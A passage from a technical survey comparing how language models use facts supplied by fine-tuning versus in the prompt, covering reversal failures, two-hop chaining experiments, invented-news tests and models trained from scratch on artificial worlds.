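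The category holdout was hard for both versions of the model. It resembles the syllogism test but provides fewer hints, because the training documents reveal only the category's parent. Including only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt may also have hurt the prompted model. A fact that appears in only one document has a one-in-eight chance of getting into such a prompt, and if the parent category is missing, nothing else in the prompt can replace it. The small advantage of context on this test therefore does not show that a model would fail to make the inference if it could read the facts.

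### Training on the model's own inferences

If a model can draw an inference from its prompt, researchers can have it write the inference down and then train on the result. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rephrase and reverse single sentences and, with the entire training set in view, work out what each document implied. Fine-tuning on the original texts and these additions brought the celebrity score close to the in-context score, and often raised the hierarchy score above its in-context score. The network can therefore store the reversed facts and answer questions with them, so an inability to do either does not explain why ordinary fine-tuning fails. Ordinary fine-tuning leaves out the step of drawing the inference, and someone has to supply the result as text. The additions do not seem to teach the model to take that step itself. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute the gains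 on strict reversals mostly to the additions containing the test questions themselves, and the gains disappeared on a second set of facts for which they made no additions.

### Invented news

The gap also appears when a model has to apply a fact to answer a question. For *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) invented 75 news items about mathematics, programming, discoveries, records and world events, and wrote five multiple-choice questions on each. In one item, mathematicians have defined the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y. The correct answer to a question about the addiplication of 3 and 4 is (3 + 4) · 4 = 28. The other options include 7 and 12, the results of addition and multiplication.

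They tested six chat models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Models with 3 billion weights or more did well when the prompt contained the news and poorly after fine-tuning on it. The two smallest often failed even with the news in the prompt, so their results are weak evidence about storing facts in weights. In both conditions the models could write out their reasoning before choosing, so the fine-tuned ones could in principle have recalled the definition and then applied it, but after plain training on the news they mostly did not.

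Part of this gap probably has nothing to do with inference. Park and colleagues report each model's best result during training, but note that accuracy had almost always dropped to zero by the end of plain fine-tuning. A model that simply didn't know the news would still get one in four questions right by guessing. Zero accuracy suggests that the models had stopped answering in the required form, perhaps because they had been trained only to recite news. Chaudhry and colleagues guarded against such damage by mixing Gemini's original instruction and reasoning data into every fine-tuning run.

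Park and colleagues also had the models write questions and answers about the news while it was in the prompt, and then trained them on those. In mathematics and programming, the larger models then scored almost as well as they did with the news in the prompt. Training on paraphrases helped much less. *New News* therefore agrees with the results on Gemini that the content of the training text matters more than how often it restates the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained on repeated statements of a fact were worse at applying it, combining it with other facts and reasoning about counterfactuals than models trained on varied examples of it. Their answers were often roughly right but failed a strict check.

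In one variation, each training conversation stated the news before giving the question and answer, and models of every size learned almost nothing. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. Next-token training changes the weights in proportion to how badly the network predicted the next token. With the news in view, the network can already predict the answer, so the weights hardly change. Lampinen and colleagues also found that splitting documents into single sentences helped fine-tuning when the documents stated facts in several ways, and they suggest a similar reason. Being good at using context can thus reduce what a model learns from a document that states a fact and later applies it, as textbooks usually do.

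### Where fine-tuning does as well or better

Context does not have the advantage for every kind of learning. In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that small transformers generalised from weights by a rule and from context by resemblance to examples. The networks were given two-feature items, with one label for AX and AW and another for BW, and then had to label BX. Under the rule, the first feature determines the label, so BX gets the same label as BW. By overall resemblance, BX is as close to AX as to BW, so either label fits equally well. Networks that had learned the items in training always followed the rule, while those given the items only in context split evenly between the two labels.

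Transformers do not always show this difference. After training on sequences that required the rule, a small network also followed it in context. A pretrained language model with 70 billion weights followed the rule in context to some extent, while one with a billion hardly did. Chan and colleagues did not test how the pretrained models would treat items stored in their weights, because that would have required control over the models' training data. The results suggest that how a model uses its context depends on its earlier training. The same may be true of reversal, since GPT-2 could not reverse a relation in its prompt until it had been trained to do so.

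The smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B did worse on some tests of the hierarchy, including syllogisms, when the documents were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Lampinen and colleagues observe that small models tend to learn poorly from a prompt.

When the task is to learn a procedure, fine-tuning benefits more from additional examples than prompting does. Lampinen and colleagues invented a procedure that transforms mathematical expressions roughly as differentiation does, but by different rules, such as changing bˣ to xᵇ and "sin" to "meep". With few examples, the prompted model did better. Adding more examples hardly changed its accuracy but raised that of the fine-tuned model.

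*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of this kind, covering 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. The researchers generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars, then used the same strings for fine-tuning or as a prompt. They tested whether a model gave new valid strings a higher probability than strings with a single ungrammatical edit. Fine-tuning worked better than prompting in most models and about equally well in the others. When the researchers altered rules of the grammar for the test, the two methods did about equally well, and both handled only the smallest change. The choice of symbols mattered much more when the strings were in the prompt, where performance was worst with tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining. This fits the drop that Lampinen and colleagues saw with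 nonsense names.

These results do not conflict with the reversal experiments. A grammar shows up in every training string, so learning it helps a network predict the next token at each step of training, whereas being able to state facts in reverse doesn't help it predict text that only states them forward.

Putting a fact in the prompt also does not guarantee a correct inference. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) identified which facts a model lacked or had wrong for each of 1,500 problems in general knowledge, programming and mathematics, then supplied the correct facts in the prompt. The models, including OpenAI's o4-mini, improved surprisingly little and sometimes did worse than without the facts. Adding more facts lowered performance further. The models sometimes failed to use the new facts, or used them but reasoned badly. Invented facts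 avoid this difficulty because they do not contradict anything the model has already learned. In-context accuracy near 100% on invented celebrities is therefore a poor guide to how well a prompt can correct what a model has learned about the real world.

### Whether the comparison is fair

An obvious objection is that the prompted model can read the facts while it answers and the fine-tuned model cannot. Ghosh and colleagues compare the two to an open-book and a closed-book exam, and students would be expected to do better with the book open. How much this matters depends on the research question. Researchers testing whether the same sentences support the same inferences in both places are right to hold the texts constant, because the difference in access is what they are testing. But to explain why the fine-tuned model fails, they first have to rule out simple forgetting.

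The rephrasing test on the hierarchy serves this purpose because it asks for trained facts in their trained direction. The prompted model's lead was larger on reversals and syllogisms than on rephrasings, so forgetting explains only part of that lead. Forgetting may explain more of the lead on syllogisms than the rephrasing scores suggest, because each syllogism needs two facts. A model that recalls each fact 90% of the time, independently, recalls both only 81% of the time.

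Ghosh and colleagues add that scoring should test whether, within each condition, the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than a wrong one. The probability of the correct answer alone is not comparable between the two conditions, because both the prompt and the weights differ. Lampinen and colleagues score answers in a way that meets this requirement, although the celebrity result shows that a habit acquired in fine-tuning can still distort the scores. Even with the same data, the computation differs, because fine-tuning does most of its computation before any question arrives, whereas a prompted model has to process the facts when it answers.

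Prompting and fine-tuning also differ in timing, whatever data is used. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes a transformer's record of its prompt as equivalent to a weight change whose step sizes the network recomputes for every question, while fine-tuning makes one fixed change. A prompted model asked "Who taught Aristotle?" can use the question to pick out the sentence about Aristotle, but fine-tuning has to store that sentence before anyone asks the question. The same paper proves that a fine-tuned model can store no more bits than its trainable weights contain, but that limit is hardly relevant to a few thousand short sentences in a large network.

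Several other differences (the random eighth of the documents, the interference in long prompts and the unfamiliar words) worked against the prompted model, which makes its lead more convincing. But the evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Lampinen and colleagues and Chaudhry and colleagues both used Gemini, and the Qwen results of Park and colleagues concern applying news items, not reversals or syllogisms.

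Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show whether fine-tuning failed to store the reverse fact or stored something that the reverse question does not retrieve. One way to find out is to have the fine-tuned model retrieve the training sentence, or reproduce it from memory, before answering. The fact would then be in its context, as it is for the prompted model, and any remaining difference would come from the retrieval.

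## Chaining facts added by fine-tuning

A two-hop question, unlike a reversal, can use each of its two facts in the direction it was trained. If a model knows both facts and still gets such a question wrong, the direction of training can't be the reason.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested this with invented facts. Their paper first appeared as *The Two-Hop Curse*, and the revised version reports successes as well as failures.

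### Russ, Hay and the city of Showing

The training data covers 693 invented triplets, each a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. The names look odd because Balesni and colleagues chose words that are single tokens for Llama 3. Each fact appears as a question and answer in thirty wordings.

For 450 of the triplets, training also includes the two-hop question, answered directly in some examples and step by step in others, which gives the model a chance to learn to chain facts. For the other 243, training includes only the single facts, in separate documents, and the model is tested on the two-hop questions about them. The full mixture has 68,580 question-and-answer pairs.

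The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four models recalled the single facts perfectly. With chain of thought, where they wrote out the intermediate step, they also reached high accuracy on the new two-hop questions, although GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o mini. When they had to answer immediately, accuracy was at chance, about 0%.

Balesni and colleagues also measured how much probability Llama and Qwen gave the right city, even when it wasn't their first choice. Throughout training, this probability stayed about as low as when the researchers shuffled the answers among the questions. GPT-3 likewise showed no sign of favoring the right answer in the likelihood test for reversals.

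The test of single facts reused questions from training, so "perfect recall" slightly overstates the result. The chain-of-thought result is better evidence that the models had learned the facts, because they had to produce both while answering a question that was not in the training data. Llama's chain-of-thought accuracy fell sharply when the training mixture had no step-by-step examples. Its accuracy without written steps was at chance under every mixture, including one with only single facts.

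### Where the chain breaks

Answering the question "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" takes two hops. The first goes from Russ to the spouse, Hay, who is the bridge entity, and the second goes from Hay to the birth city, Showing.

With chain of thought, the model writes "Russ is married to Hay". This puts "Hay" in the text, where the model processes it like any other word. The model learned in training what follows "Hay was born in", so it can add "Showing".

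Without written steps, the network has to do both lookups internally. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. Some layer has to turn "Russ's spouse" into an internal state that stands for Hay, and layers above it have to use that state to look up Showing.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that the chain breaks between these two steps. Training on "Russ is married to Hay" teaches the network to form a state that makes it output "Hay". Training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. Neither sentence requires the network to respond to the state that outputs "Hay" as it would to the word "Hay" in its input.

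The researchers tried two ways of getting Llama 3 8B to chain the facts. One addressed the possibility that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. If the link from Russ to Hay sits in a higher layer than the link from Hay to Showing, the network retrieves Hay too late to use it. But facts spread at random over the layers would be in the right order about half the time, so this problem alone should leave accuracy near 50%, not 0%. The researchers still trained the spouse facts into the lowest layers and the birthplace facts into the layers above, then trained all layers on two-hop examples. The model still could not chain the facts.

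The other repair rewarded the network for making the bridge entity readable from its internal state partway through the question. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not reliably for new ones, so the experiment does not show whether it could have completed the second hop if it had found Hay.

### Facts that share a document or a prompt

The same model did better when the two facts appeared together. In one condition, each fine-tuning document stated both facts of a triplet, always with the spouse before the birthplace. In another, Balesni and colleagues did no fine-tuning and put the facts in the prompt, along with ten other triplets in random order. The model gave some correct answers without chain of thought in both conditions.

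Putting the facts in the same document makes the task easier in a way that may have little to do with chaining. Balesni and colleagues suggest that if "Showing" follows "Russ" in the same document, next-token training can link the two names directly. When they inserted other material between the facts, details about Russ and Hay, such as their heights and love of climbing, made little difference. Facts about three other triplets lowered accuracy, and facts about ten lowered it to chance, although the right answers were still more probable than shuffled ones.

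Even the result with three other triplets does not prove that the model chained the facts. A model that remembered only which four cities appeared in Russ's document could guess the right one a quarter of the time, far more often than by guessing among all the cities. A better test would compare the right city only with the other cities in that document. The prompt condition needs a similar correction, because a random choice among its eleven cities is right about 9% of the time.

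### One invented fact and one natural fact

The clearest success came from joining an invented fact to one learned in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on sentences such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language. The fact that Martin Odersky created Scala had to come from pretraining. They built 17 data sets of about twenty invented facts each, covering different kinds of bridge entity (here, Scala), and asked 63 types of two-hop question.

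| Facts and question | Accuracy without chain of thought |
|---|---|
| Invented fact alone | Over 99% |
| Natural fact alone | About 65% |
| Invented fact chained to natural fact | About 20% |
| Two invented facts chained, from separate documents | About 0% |

If the model had chained the facts whenever it could recall both, it should have scored about 64% on the mixed questions, assuming that recalling one fact is independent of recalling the other. Its actual score was roughly a third of that. Accuracy also varied widely with the kind of entity.

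The right answers were much more probable than shuffled ones, so guessing common answers does not explain the 20%. Balesni and colleagues conclude that shortcuts cannot account for the result, but one of their examples leaves some room for doubt. It gives Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's country of birth as Finland, and Virtanen is a common Finnish surname. A model could guess facts about Finland from the name alone, though the name would not help with her favourite programming language.

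The mixed experiment used a lower learning rate, more passes through the data and no paraphrases, but in preliminary tests these differences did not explain the gap between the two settings. The suspected mismatch between output and input also does not explain by itself why Scala can serve as a bridge but Hay cannot. Balesni and colleagues call the mixed result surprising and leave the explanation open.

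### A ranking of five chess players

People routinely make inferences of this kind. Han and McClelland's *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't* (Cognitive Science Society conference, 2025) gives the example of someone who learns that "X is bigger than Jupiter". That person can also tell that Jupiter is smaller than X and, because they already know that Jupiter is larger than the Earth, that X is larger than the Earth.

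Their experiment used a chain made entirely of new facts, an invented ranking of five famous Americans (Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy) by skill at chess. People and models learned only how neighbours in the ranking compare, from true-or-false statements that always named the same member of each pair first. The test covered all ten pairs in both orders.

Han and McClelland fine-tuned three chat models with 67 to 70 billion weights. Every run reached 100% on the trained statements. On reversed statements, the models scored at chance (50%). They did better than chance on pairs of players with one or two others between them, and better still on the pair at the two ends of the order.

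A model can answer the end pair without chaining, because the top player wins every comparison in training and the bottom player loses every one. This could explain why the end pair scores high despite being the longest chain. The lower scores on the other distant pairs are also hard to interpret, because each of those inferences includes at least one reversal.

Human participants averaged 90% when Einstein ranked above Presley and 86% when Presley ranked above Einstein. The fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73%. Those figures include the statements the models had learned perfectly. The comparison somewhat favours the human participants, because Han and McClelland excluded 18 of the 72 people for not learning the statements well enough.

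Many of the successful participants said they had worked out the whole ranking and kept it in mind. They scored about ten percentage points higher than the others and answered faster. The models did not work out the ranking themselves. With the learning examples in the prompt, they scored higher than their fine-tuned versions but lower than the humans. When the prompt instead gave Llama 3.1 70B the ranking as one ordered list, and the model could reason in writing, it answered almost perfectly. Fine-tuning had trained the models to judge eight separate statements, which they could do without working out the ranking.

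### New facts that reach old knowledge

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, studied how a model can infer the implications of a fact it learned in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion weights, on facts about twenty invented people, then tested it on questions that combine these facts with knowledge from pretraining.

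In one data set, the new fact is the first hop. The model learns "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and has to complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". In the other, the new fact is the second hop. The model learns "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe" and has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

Feng and colleagues ranked twenty possible answers by the probability the model gave each, and scored the model by the right answer's rank. A score of 0 means the right answer came first, and random ordering gives an average of 9.5. Like multiple choice, this measure is more lenient than exact match.

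In their account, the network's components play three roles. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components process the question into a form that retrieves the fact, and downstream components turn the retrieved fact into the answer. For the language question, the informative components supply Tokyo and the downstream components map Tokyo to Japanese.

To find the informative components, the researchers consider what happens when one component C of the original network receives its fine-tuned weights and everything else stays the same:

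I_C = R[W_C ← W′_C] − R

R is the log probability of the right answer in the original network, and W_C and W′_C are the component's original and fine-tuned weights. A large I_C means the change in this component alone makes the answer more likely. The researchers estimated these scores with a linear approximation, then checked the result by freezing some layers during fine-tuning so that those layers could not store the new facts.

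| Layers frozen during fine-tuning | Mean rank, new fact is the first hop | Mean rank, new fact is the second hop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All, so no new facts learned | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts perfectly in the first three rows, so either group of layers can hold them. But the inferences it could make depended on which layers held them. A fact about where John Doe lives must be stored early enough for later layers to get from Tokyo to Japanese, while a fact about Tokyo's mayor must be stored late enough for earlier layers to get from the temple to Tokyo. *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, which describes transplanting fine-tuned weights into a pretrained model, also reports two ways a model can recall a new fact, either at the words that name the entity or at the last word before the answer.

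Balesni and colleagues trained two invented facts into layers in a suitable order, but the model still did not chain them. Having facts in the right layers therefore seems necessary but not sufficient. They are also somewhat cautious about the results on OLMo because the tests covered only one kind of link, between people and cities, so they varied the bridge entity across 17 data sets.

### The effect of training order

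A model can infer what follows from a fine-tuned fact only if the rest of the network can use what fine-tuning stored. Feng and colleagues propose that a model acquires this ability in pretraining, when it is trained on the implications of facts it has already learned. Suppose it has learned which city John Doe lives in and is then trained on a sentence about the language people speak in John Doe's city. It can memorise the new sentence separately or learn to derive the language from the stored city. If the implication comes first, the model has no stored city to use and can only memorise the sentence.

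To test this, the researchers made up a new kind of implication. They paired each of twenty cities with an animal, such as Tokyo with a tiger, and invented the verbs "dax" and "wug", so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implies "John Doe wug the tiger". They trained OLMo on the facts and implications for eighty people, with the facts first, the implications first or both mixed together. They then trained it on only the "dax" facts for twenty new people and tested whether it could supply the animal implied for each.

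The model learned the original facts and implications in all three orders. It generalised to the new people much better after seeing the facts first or mixed with the implications than after seeing the implications first. Since the mixed order also worked, the advantage does not come simply from studying the implications last. The model still generalised a little with the implications first, and Feng and colleagues do not know why.

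They also tried to isolate what the model had learned from the implications. They trained a model on the facts and then on the implications, and calculated how its weights changed in the second stage. They then added this change to another copy of the model, which had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals that matched the copy's own cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13, which memorisation of the original animals alone would not explain. Adding the weight change from a model trained on the implications alone gave an average rank of only 8.38. The animals that matched the original cities also became more likely in the copy, so the original model had partly memorised them too.

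These effects depended heavily on the training settings. At one learning rate, OLMo learned both the facts and their implications, but at a rate about three times higher, it learned the facts and ranked the implications much worse. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B showed the same general pattern, but more weakly and under fewer settings. A single run in which a model recalls a new fact but misses its implications is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning cannot teach them.

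### Inferences from many documents

In other experiments, models have made inferences that no single training document states. *Taken out of Context* (2023), by much of the team that later described the reversal curse, tested whether models fine-tuned on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that answers in German, would behave as described. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned models on distances between an unnamed city and known cities, and found that a model could then name the city.

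Feng and colleagues cite both papers as evidence that models sometimes infer the implications of facts they were trained on. Neither shows that a model can reliably chain two arbitrary facts. Balesni and colleagues describe the evidence for two-hop reasoning in *Taken out of Context* as inconclusive because performance varied greatly between domains. The city experiment is a different kind of task because every document contains evidence about the same hidden fact. A network that represents the unnamed city as Paris can predict all the distances better, so next-token training rewards that inference. But linking Russ to Showing does not help the network predict either of the sentences about Russ and Hay.

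Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested which existing knowledge supports such inferences. They took a relation that a model had already learned, such as the continent of each place, and assigned each answer a random label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then fine-tuned the model on the labels of individual places, such as "crab" for Paris, presenting them as emblems in a novel and never mentioning continents. Finally, they asked the model for the emblem of a place left out of training, such as Munich.

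The model can answer by linking Munich to Europe and Europe to "crab". It learned the first link in pretraining but has to infer the second from the examples, because no training sentence gives an emblem for Europe. All eleven models in the study, with 2 to 27 billion weights, learned the emblems of the training places perfectly. Their accuracy on new places varied across the 70 relations.

The best predictor of accuracy on new places was how accurately a linear classifier could identify the original answer from the model's internal state before fine-tuning. The classifier scored each continent by a weighted sum of the numbers in the state at the word "Munich". Across relations, the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92, depending on the model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the entities appeared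 in pretraining text, and the numbers of answers and training examples.

A model may therefore be able to state that Munich is in Europe without having that fact in a form that helps it learn something new. The errors also suggest this. When a model made an error such as giving Munich the emblem for Asia, the continent matching the wrong emblem was more often among the classifier's top answers than among the model's own. However, these are correlations, and Mehri and Schütze did not test whether changing how a model represents a relation would improve its inferences.

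### Practice at the second hop

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, studied why chains fail in models that they trained from scratch, which let them control every fact. Their artificial world has 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts. They trained the models on all the facts but used only 95% of them in two-hop examples. The other 5%, called unpractised in the table below, appeared only as single facts. The main model was a small eight-layer transformer.

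| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary model on new two-hop questions | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Unpractised | Practised | Improves later in training | 97% |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance | 97% |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance | 84% |

Whether the ordinary model succeeds depends on the second fact. By its fifth layer, the network has formed a state for the bridge entity. Zhang and colleagues replaced this state with one that a different fact about the same entity had produced, and checked whether the final answer stayed correct. It did so more often as training went on, and this rate rose along with accuracy on new questions. The network had come to represent an entity the same way whichever fact led to it.

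The failures occur above that layer. When the network answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer, so the upper layers only have to turn it into an output word. For a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up a second fact, starting from the network's internal representation of the bridge entity. They learn to do this for facts that serve as second hops in training, but training never requires them to do it for other facts.

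Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by training the upper layers on the unpractised facts, using internal states instead of words as input. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, although they added no two-hop examples. They also built the looped model, which runs the same four layers twice and uses the first run's output as the second run's input. Facts that these layers learned with words as input can then also be used with internal states as input. Chain of thought achieves something similar by turning the bridge entity back into a word. In a natural-language data set, looped models also correctly answered 62 to 79% of two-hop questions with unpractised second facts.

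### What separates the successes from the failures

Practice at the second hop explains most of the results from fine-tuning as well:

| Test without written steps | New fact or facts | Had the model practised the second hop? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russ to Hay to Showing | Both | No | About 0% |
| Nadia to Scala to its creator | First hop | Possibly, in pretraining | About 20% |
| New person to Tokyo to tiger | First hop | Yes, with eighty other people | Success if the facts came first or mixed |
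| Munich to Europe to "crab" | Second hop, never stated | Yes, with the training places | Varies with the relation |
| Temple to Tokyo to its mayor | Second hop | No | Mean rank 1.80 out of twenty |

In the experiment with Russ and Hay, the models trained on 450 worked examples of chaining, none of which used Hay's birthplace as the second hop. In the tiger experiment, the model had already used the link from Tokyo to the tiger for other people and only had to learn who belonged to Tokyo. This difference explains why training on two-hop examples helped in the tiger experiment but not in the other.

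The temple question fits this pattern less well. OLMo had never used the name of Tokyo's new mayor as a second hop, but it ranked the right name far above chance. The result was weaker than for new first hops, and the other models also did worse on these questions, so lack of practice may still have mattered. But it did not completely block the inference in OLMo, whereas it did in Zhang and colleagues' models.

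Familiarity with the bridge entity may explain the exception. Pretraining text mentions Tokyo in many facts, sometimes as the answer and sometimes as the subject, which could give the network one internal state that works in both roles. Hay appears in only two facts, once in each role. If familiarity is the reason, two new facts joined by Tokyo should chain better than two joined by Hay, even without practice at the second hop. None of these studies tested that combination.

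## Models trained from scratch on artificial worlds

Results from the fine-tuning experiments may reflect too few added facts or interference from the model's earlier training. Researchers can avoid both problems by starting from random weights and training only on text about an invented world. They also know every fact in the text, the order in which each sentence states it and how often it appears. Zhang and colleagues used this design to study two-hop questions, and it also works for studying reversals.

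### A hundred thousand biographies

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) found the reversal failure at about the same time as Berglund and colleagues, but in models trained from scratch. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and gave each one a date and city of birth, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's city. Each person has a six-sentence biography that begins with their name and states these attributes. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, and studied Communications. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 12-layer GPT-2-style network on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

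The model answered forward questions, such as where Anya was born, more accurately when its training text was more varied. It got 9.7% right when trained on one biography per person, and more than 96% right when trained on five versions of each biography that differed in wording and sentence order.

Reverse questions give the attributes and ask for the name. The easiest kind gives all six attributes and asks only for the first name, which is one of 400, so a random guess is right 0.25% of the time. Accuracy was near zero even on these questions, although the model had been trained on the same questions about 50,000 other people. It stayed near zero when Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions into the original training, and when they used five million people and networks 5.5 times as large.

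In one version of the text, every sentence begins with the full name. Anya's date of birth is then followed by her name in the next sentence, the same order as in the reverse question and its answer. The model still failed, probably because it could copy the name from the previous sentence instead of recalling it from the date, much as in the contextual shadowing that Park and colleagues describe. Accuracy improved only when the biographies gave some attributes before first mentioning the name.

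Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Their evidence is strong for biographies of this kind, but the general claim conflicts with the findings of Kim and colleagues. They trained models from scratch on artificial networks of relations, and the models inferred reverse facts they had not seen. The structure of the training data may therefore matter as well as word order.

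The same models also had trouble using facts in the trained direction. Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had the luckier major. After training on questions about 50,000 people, the model was right 53.9% of the time, against a baseline of 50.5%, although it could name almost anyone's major. When it first wrote down the two majors, it was right 99.6% of the time. Including this step in the training examples hardly helped when the model had to answer without writing down the majors (55.0%).

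### Fathers, sons and friends

Zhu and colleagues built a world of three-person groups. In each group, two people have an inverse relation (father and son, husband and wife, or uncle and niece), two have a symmetric relation (friends, brothers or spouses), and everyone has a job. For most groups, the text states each relation in both directions. The researchers turned these facts into paragraphs, usually ten for each group, using four sentence patterns and putting the sentences in random order.

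For 500 test groups, the text leaves out one direction of each relation. It may contain "A is the father of B", for example, but never "B is the son of A". The researchers trained GPT-2-style networks on all the paragraphs and then fine-tuned them on questions about the fully described groups only. Three kinds of test followed:

| Test | What training stated about A and B | Prompt | Right answer |
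|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | "A is the father of B" | "Who is the father of B?" | A |
| Inverse relation | "A is the father of B" | "Who is the son of A?" | B |
| Inference in context | Nothing | "A is the father of B. Who is the son of A?" | B |

Accuracy on the inverse-relation test rose above 95%. This is consistent with the reversal curse, because in "Who is the son of A?" A comes first and the answer is B, the same order as in the training sentence. The network also needs to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", which it learns from the fully described groups.

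Accuracy was far lower on questions that give B and ask for A, such as "B is the son of whom?" The drop was about as large for symmetric relations, where the model has no inverse word to learn, so Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop to the order of the names.

Reverse accuracy was above zero, however, and reached about 50% at best on memory questions about people, such as "Who is the father of B?" The format of the training text probably explains part of this. Each sentence puts A before B, but the sentences come in random order, and the text also gives B a job and a friend or relative. In half of the possible orders, B's name appears before A's, as in "B works as a chef. A is the father of B." This order trains the network to predict A's name when B's is already in the context. The gap between forward and reverse questions might have been wider with isolated sentences like those of Berglund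 and colleagues.

Zhu and colleagues also report that the gap disappears for jobs, which appear in the text in both orders ("chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef"). But the two job questions they compare, "What is the job of A?" and "A's job is what?", both give the person and ask for the job. Because the questions run in the same direction, their equal scores are no evidence that training in both orders removes the reversal curse.

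For comparison, the researchers trained a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked words from the text on both sides. Its accuracy was nearly the same on forward and reverse memory questions, and about 4% higher on the reverse ones. This supports the explanation based on order, but besides changing the objective, the researchers also added single sentences and parts of paragraphs to the diffusion model's training text. They claim only that there was no gap, because their method for fine-tuning diffusion models was still immature.

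### More data helps inference in context and hurts inference from weights

When trained on 2,000 fully described groups, the 12-layer network inferred missing facts about the test groups from its weights more than 95% of the time. But it failed almost completely when given a fact about unfamiliar people in the prompt and asked for the inverse. Increasing the number of training groups had opposite effects on the two abilities.

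The network's in-context accuracy rose abruptly as the number of groups increased. Before the question-and-answer fine-tuning, Zhu and colleagues had it complete prompts such as "A is the father of B. B is the son of". With 5,000 groups, it correctly completed 18% of the inverse relations and 34% of the symmetric ones. With 10,000 groups, it completed 95% and 97%. When the prompt ended in a question, accuracy jumped only after 20,000 groups, reaching about 85%. Accuracy also depended on the variety of the text. With 10,000 groups but only one paragraph for each, the network completed 13.5% of the inverse relations and 18.7% of the symmetric ones.

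Inference from weights instead fell, to below 5% with 200,000 groups. The context–weights gap therefore went from strongly negative to strongly positive, although the rule and the type of network stayed the same.

The network's accuracy on memory questions also dropped towards zero, because a network of fixed size had to store facts about some 600,000 people. The falling score on inferences therefore does not mean that the network lost the rule relating fathers to sons. Adding layers restored much of the lost accuracy on inferences. In terms of the four-condition test, the network failed the reverse question without context partly because it no longer stored the forward fact.

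Two layers were enough for a network to complete about 85% of the prompts in context, but it inferred almost nothing from its weights. A three-layer network could do both, though not with the same amount of data. In a run with 20,000 groups, the 12-layer network learned to apply the rule in context after about 20 passes through the text, before its inferences from weights improved. A network can therefore learn a rule before it has memorised the facts that the rule applies to. A rule with more steps took more examples to learn. When the prompt stated that A is the father of B and B the father of C, the network almost never identified A as C's grandfather after training on 50,000 groups, but did so 47.6% of the time after training on 100,000.

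### Two-hop questions after very long training

A network may fit its training data perfectly and start to generalise only much later, a phenomenon called grokking. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) observed it in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using an artificial world the same size as Zhang and colleagues'. As in that study, 5% of the facts appeared in training only on their own, so the network was never trained to chain them.

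The eight-layer network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Until then, it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions about practised facts. Accuracy on these questions became nearly perfect after roughly 50 times as many steps, but accuracy on chains of two unpractised facts was still zero after two million steps.

Wang and colleagues explain the late improvement by the number of items that the network has to store. Suppose the text contains F facts and φ two-hop examples for every fact. A network can memorise all the examples, or it can store the facts and chain them:

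memorising: F + φF = (1 + φ)F items

chaining: at most 2F items

Chaining can require storing up to 2F items, because the network needs one copy of a fact in its lower layers for the first hop and another in its upper layers for the second. In the run above, φ was 7.2, so memorising took 8.2F items. Training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favours the solution that needs less storage. Counting items is a crude way to measure storage, but its predictions held up. The improvement came earlier with stronger weight decay or a higher φ. At φ = 18, the network answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting the training data. Enlarging the world while keeping φ constant did not change the relative speed.

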